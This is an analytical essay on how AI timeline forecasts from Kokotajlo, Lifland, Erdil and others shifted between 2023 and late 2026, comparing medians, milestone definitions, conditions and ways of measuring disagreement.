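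These tests should matter more to Erdil because his milestone is remote work itself, but they support only part of his view. The failures at Epoch fit his claim that real work depends on judgement and attention to detail that benchmarks leave out. The rate of improvement on the RLI is much harder to reconcile with a long wait, unless progress soon slows or the projects turn out to be far easier than jobs. A model that completed 90% of RLI projects but still failed at Epoch would be good evidence that the projects are easier. If AI passed both tests before 2030, a median of 2040 would be difficult to defend.

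## Whether the forecasts converged, diverged or changed their milestones

The published dates and their milestones changed considerably between April 2025 and November 2026, though tests of real remote work had little influence on the dates. The table lists the main forecasts.

| Date of statement | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo; Erdil | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027; 2063 | None stated |
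| April 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | SC | 2028; 2030 | Lifland: no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | AGI | 2028; 2031 | Unclear |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | None stated |
| April 2025 | Besiroglu | AI able to do everything people do remotely | 2040 | None stated |
| Spring 2025 | Barnett | Economic growth above 5% a year | 2035 to 2040 | None stated |
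| Second half of 2025 | Sevilla and Edelman | AI able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a person | 2034 and 2035 (most likely years) | None stated |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | AC | Late 2029; early 2032 | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | TED-AI | December 2030; January 2035 | Unclear |
| 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | AC | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | Unclear |
| 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | TED-AI | Mid-2029; mid-2033 | Unclear |
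| 16 August 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | AC | November 2027; January 2030 | AI advances as fast as is technically feasible |
| 16 August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 | The same |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and four co-authors | SAR | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| 10 November 2026 | The same six | TED-AI | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | The same |
| 27 November 2026 | Erdil | "Full automation" | 2040 | None stated |

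Kokotajlo's latest median for TED-AI is probably close to the start of 2028, or some months later, though this is an inference. The six authors' probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 fall on both sides of 50%. Kokotajlo told Patel that even the earlier step, fully automated AI research, was only slightly more likely than not in 2027, so he can hardly be much more confident of TED-AI by then.

### The gap in years

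When Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question in *AI Timelines* in 2023, their medians were 36 years apart. The gap was about 17 years in April 2025 and about 12 and a half in November 2026. On this measure their forecasts have converged, almost entirely because Erdil changed his. His median is about 23 years earlier than it was in 2023, while Kokotajlo's is within a year of his 2023 median.

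By January 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median to December 2030. If Erdil still expected 2045 at that point, the gap between them had narrowed to about 14 years, and Kokotajlo would have appeared to be moving toward Erdil's view. By April, the gap had returned to nearly 16 years.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts also converged. The gap between their AGI medians grew from three years in April 2025 to four in January 2026, but by November 2026 even the most cautious of the six authors gave TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. If the monthly chance stayed the same after 2027, that author's median would be around September 2028, within about a year of Kokotajlo's.

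### The gap as a ratio

Erdil has measured disagreement differently, by comparing how long each forecaster expected to wait. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he put his own forecast and Barnett's perhaps "a factor of three" apart. By this measure, Erdil and Kokotajlo appear further apart than before. Where a forecast gives only a year, the waits below are measured to the middle of that year, as in the AI Futures Project's own records.

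| Date | Kokotajlo's wait, in years | Erdil's wait, in years | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | 4 | 40 | 36 | 10 to 1 |
| April 2025 | 3.2 | 20 | 17 | 6 to 1 |
| November 2026 | 1.1 | 13.6 | 12.5 | 12 to 1 |
| November 2026, if both had kept their April 2025 dates | 1.6 | 18.4 | 17 | 11 or 12 to 1 |

Most of the apparent divergence arose because Kokotajlo's date was getting closer, as the last row shows. If neither man had changed his mind after April 2025, the ratio would still have nearly doubled, and it would become enormous just before that date. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in the nearer forecast. If Kokotajlo's median is autumn 2028 instead of the start of that year, the ratio falls from 12 to about 7, while the gap between the two forecasts shrinks by less than a year.

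Measuring disagreement by the difference in years also has a fault, because the same gap matters less when both dates are further away. An accountant deciding whether to retrain would act very differently on forecasts of one year and six years, but would hardly care about the difference between 31 and 36. Ratios capture this, so they are useful for comparing forecasts made on the same day, but they are a poor way to tell whether two people have moved closer over time.

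### The chance of the same event

Probabilities avoid both problems if they are for the same event and deadline. Patel gives two such probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil's was around 20% and Kokotajlo's was above 50% in November 2026.

The published figures from April 2025 allow a close but not exact comparison. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, so he gave it roughly even odds of happening before 2029. Erdil gave a software-only singularity a 10% chance within ten years, so his chance for the first four of those years must have been below 10%. The two were at least 40 percentage points apart. They are now at least 30 points apart, but Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" is only a lower bound. If he meant 60%, the gap in percentage points has hardly changed.

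Erdil and Kokotajlo converged on this question, mostly because Erdil's probability at least doubled. The change is clearer in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 9 to 1 against, and a 20% chance is 4 to 1 against. In April 2025, moving Erdil to even odds would have required evidence at least nine times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that wasn't. In November 2026, evidence four times as likely would have been enough. Even if Kokotajlo is at 60%, his odds are six times Erdil's, which is still a smaller gap than before.

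More data won't necessarily close the rest of the gap. Epoch AI pointed out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about dates, because they disagree about how much those scores indicate about human-level AI. It considered this a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize. A higher score therefore shifts one side's date a lot but barely changes the other's.

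### What the changes of milestone are worth

A forecaster can appear to change a date by changing what it refers to. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by "timelines", from the first AI with a particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. In the first table, what the forecast dates refer to changed in five ways.

| Change | Effect on the date, with beliefs held fixed | Did the forecasters disclose it? |
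| --- | --- | --- |
| SC to AC, December 2025 | Earlier, by perhaps half a year | Yes |
| Main focus moves from AC to SAR, November 2026 | Later | Yes |
| AGI to TED-AI | Probably small, in an unclear direction | Yes |
| Condition that nobody slows AI down, August 2026 | Earlier, or no change | Yes |
| "Remote work" to "full automation", November 2026 | Later, if it now includes physical work | No |

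Unlike AC, SC has to be fast and cheap, and Lifland's original model added roughly half a year for this. Adding the same interval to their August 2026 forecasts for AC gives an SC date of roughly May 2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Measured by the same milestone, both men's forecasts moved later and then earlier over sixteen months, ending about where they started.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for SAR moved from the end of 2028 into 2027 in less than three months. Readers who followed only the headline dates might miss this large revision, because the headline milestone also changed from AC to SAR, which is harder. His August forecast put AC in November 2027, and the November forecast put SAR in 2027. Lifland and colleagues disclosed the revision by reporting his old SAR forecast near the start of the update.

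Their title was less helpful because it said the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all", which implied a return to the group's original forecast. When Kokotajlo published the scenario, 2027 was his most likely year but his median was later, so a 2027 median would be earlier than his original one.

The AGI record is the hardest to check because the AI Futures Project compiled it from statements made over eight years about different events. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 is about a "point of no return", his November 2023 entry is about remote jobs, and his April 2025 entry is about the intelligence explosion. Lifland's 2021 entry is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. The group quoted its sources and warned that the forecasting question behind Kokotajlo's 2018 figure might resolve before TED-AI, so readers can see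 where the milestones change. The series has used TED-AI throughout since late 2025, so the reversal in 2026 is much more reliable than small movements in the older part of the record.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a rough idea of how much a change of standard could matter. In it, Scott Alexander estimated the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gave a 25% chance that it would be less than a year, 50% less than four years, and 75% less than ten. TED-AI falls between those two levels, so replacing it with Erdil's lower standard of skill might bring Kokotajlo's date forward by a year or two at most. His median is only about a year away, which also limits how far forward it can move.

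Erdil's remote-work forecast could have shifted further if his 2040 date also covers physical jobs. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* suggested that AI might automate much knowledge work before physical jobs, because robotics was progressing more slowly. If physical work takes five years longer to automate than remote work, his remote-work median would be 2035, ten years earlier than in April 2025 and only about seven years after Kokotajlo's date for TED-AI.

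The same applies if Erdil meant the date when employers have finished replacing people. Astral Codex Ten predicts that human-level AI will take longer to spread through the economy than to become superhuman, which implies a median of more than four years.

It is quite possible that Erdil changed nothing and that "full automation" was just Patel's shorthand. Patel was equally loose in his introduction to *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, where he said both Erdil and Besiroglu had "2045+ timelines", although Besiroglu's date was earlier.

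### The condition that nobody slows AI down

Before August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters were answering slightly different questions. Lifland and colleagues explained that their supplementary materials implied they were adjusting for things like government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about it and some were assuming the opposite. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible, and edited the materials to match.

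Assuming that nobody slows down can only make a forecast date earlier or leave it unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, but also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027. The unconditional chance is then 44%, so the median is no longer in 2027, and the forecaster can say "probably in 2027" only if nobody slows down.

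The assumption of no deliberate slowdown probably explains little of the change in forecasts since April 2025, because Lifland's original forecast for SC already included it. It matters more for the comparison with Erdil, who stated no such condition. If Erdil's 20% allows for governments or companies stepping in, and Kokotajlo's 50% doesn't, then part of the gap between them comes from that difference rather than from disagreement about the technology.

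The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and an international agreement to follow. If that happens, SAR won't arrive in 2027, and nobody will learn whether it would have arrived without the pause.

Changes in labels and conditions explain very little of the change in these forecasts. For the same milestone, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later and then about three years earlier. Lifland's moved about three and a half years later, then to a date earlier than his original 2031. Erdil's moved at least five years earlier.

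### Whether other forecasters moved the same way

FutureSearch tracks fifteen median forecasts from individuals, its own team and the forecasting site Metaculus. Most had been moving earlier, but several moved later during 2025, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community. Only the forecast of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, moved earlier that year. In early 2026, every revision was again to an earlier date.

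So the AI Futures Project's change of direction in 2026 was part of a wider one. But the tracker's author admits that some of the forecasts fit its definition only loosely, and the chart rounds the date each forecast was made to one of four dates, so a "late 2025" revision might be from January 2026. As long as each forecaster kept to one definition, these problems affect the exact gaps between their forecasts more than the direction each forecaster moved.

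A bigger problem is that the fifteen forecasters are not independent, so their moving together may reflect only four or five separate judgements. Five of them contributed to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote the scenario, Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote its timelines forecast, and FutureSearch supplied estimates for that forecast. The forecasters also influence one another. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, and he announced his August 2025 median after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. In mid-2024, Lifland moved his own date earlier, partly, he said, because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner.

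Forecasts kept moving in the same direction after the tracker ended. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast 13 years in the 2023 dialogue. Cotra wrote that METR's report on Anthropic "naively" pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had projected.

### Should anyone have seen the revisions coming?

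FutureSearch's advice that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update is slightly too strict. Today's probability only has to equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster expects to hold later. A forecaster at 50% can think there is a 70% chance that new evidence will raise the figure to 60%, as long as it would otherwise fall to about 27%. The direction is then fairly predictable, even though the average change is zero.

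Medians can also move later without any change in the forecaster's view, because each month without AGI rules out the earliest dates. This effect was small for Kokotajlo. Suppose that in April 2025 he gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by January 2026, and about 15% a year around 2028. Ruling out arrival by January 2026 would then move his median by about two months, but it moved by two and a half years.

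The pattern of his revisions proves little by itself. Since January 2025 he has moved his forecast later four times in a row, then earlier three times in a row. If coin tosses had decided the direction of each revision, the direction would have changed at most once about 11% of the time. He also published often, so he may have spread a single change of mind over several revisions.

Better evidence is that in December 2025 he published dates that he already expected to move earlier, and he later did so. Those dates were later than he really believed, unless he also saw a small chance of moving them much later. The tracker's author similarly admits to having a feeling about which way the next update will go.

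Some of the movement in the forecasts was probably noise. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first claimed to be between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked the numbers and decided they were closer to Lifland, but admitted that these views were not very stable on reflection. Similarly, Lifland can't remember exactly why his AGI median went from 2050 to 2038, or why it then went to 2035.

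It is also normal for a forecast to become less certain when its predicted date moves later. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about AC. It replied that the data should do so on average, but that evidence against short timelines could increase the uncertainty by spreading the probability over more distant years. Kokotajlo's December 2030 forecast was therefore probably less certain than his 2028 forecast and easier for new evidence to shift.

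None of the milestones has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the 2025 revisions made the forecasts worse, but progress since then suggests that the revisions went too far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd, the only person in FutureSearch's tracker whose forecast had moved earlier during 2025. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they overestimated progress only a little.

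The AI Futures Project's forecasts were also somewhat optimistic, but the slower pace of events justified delaying them by only months. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median by two and a half years, then reversed the whole change within eleven months.
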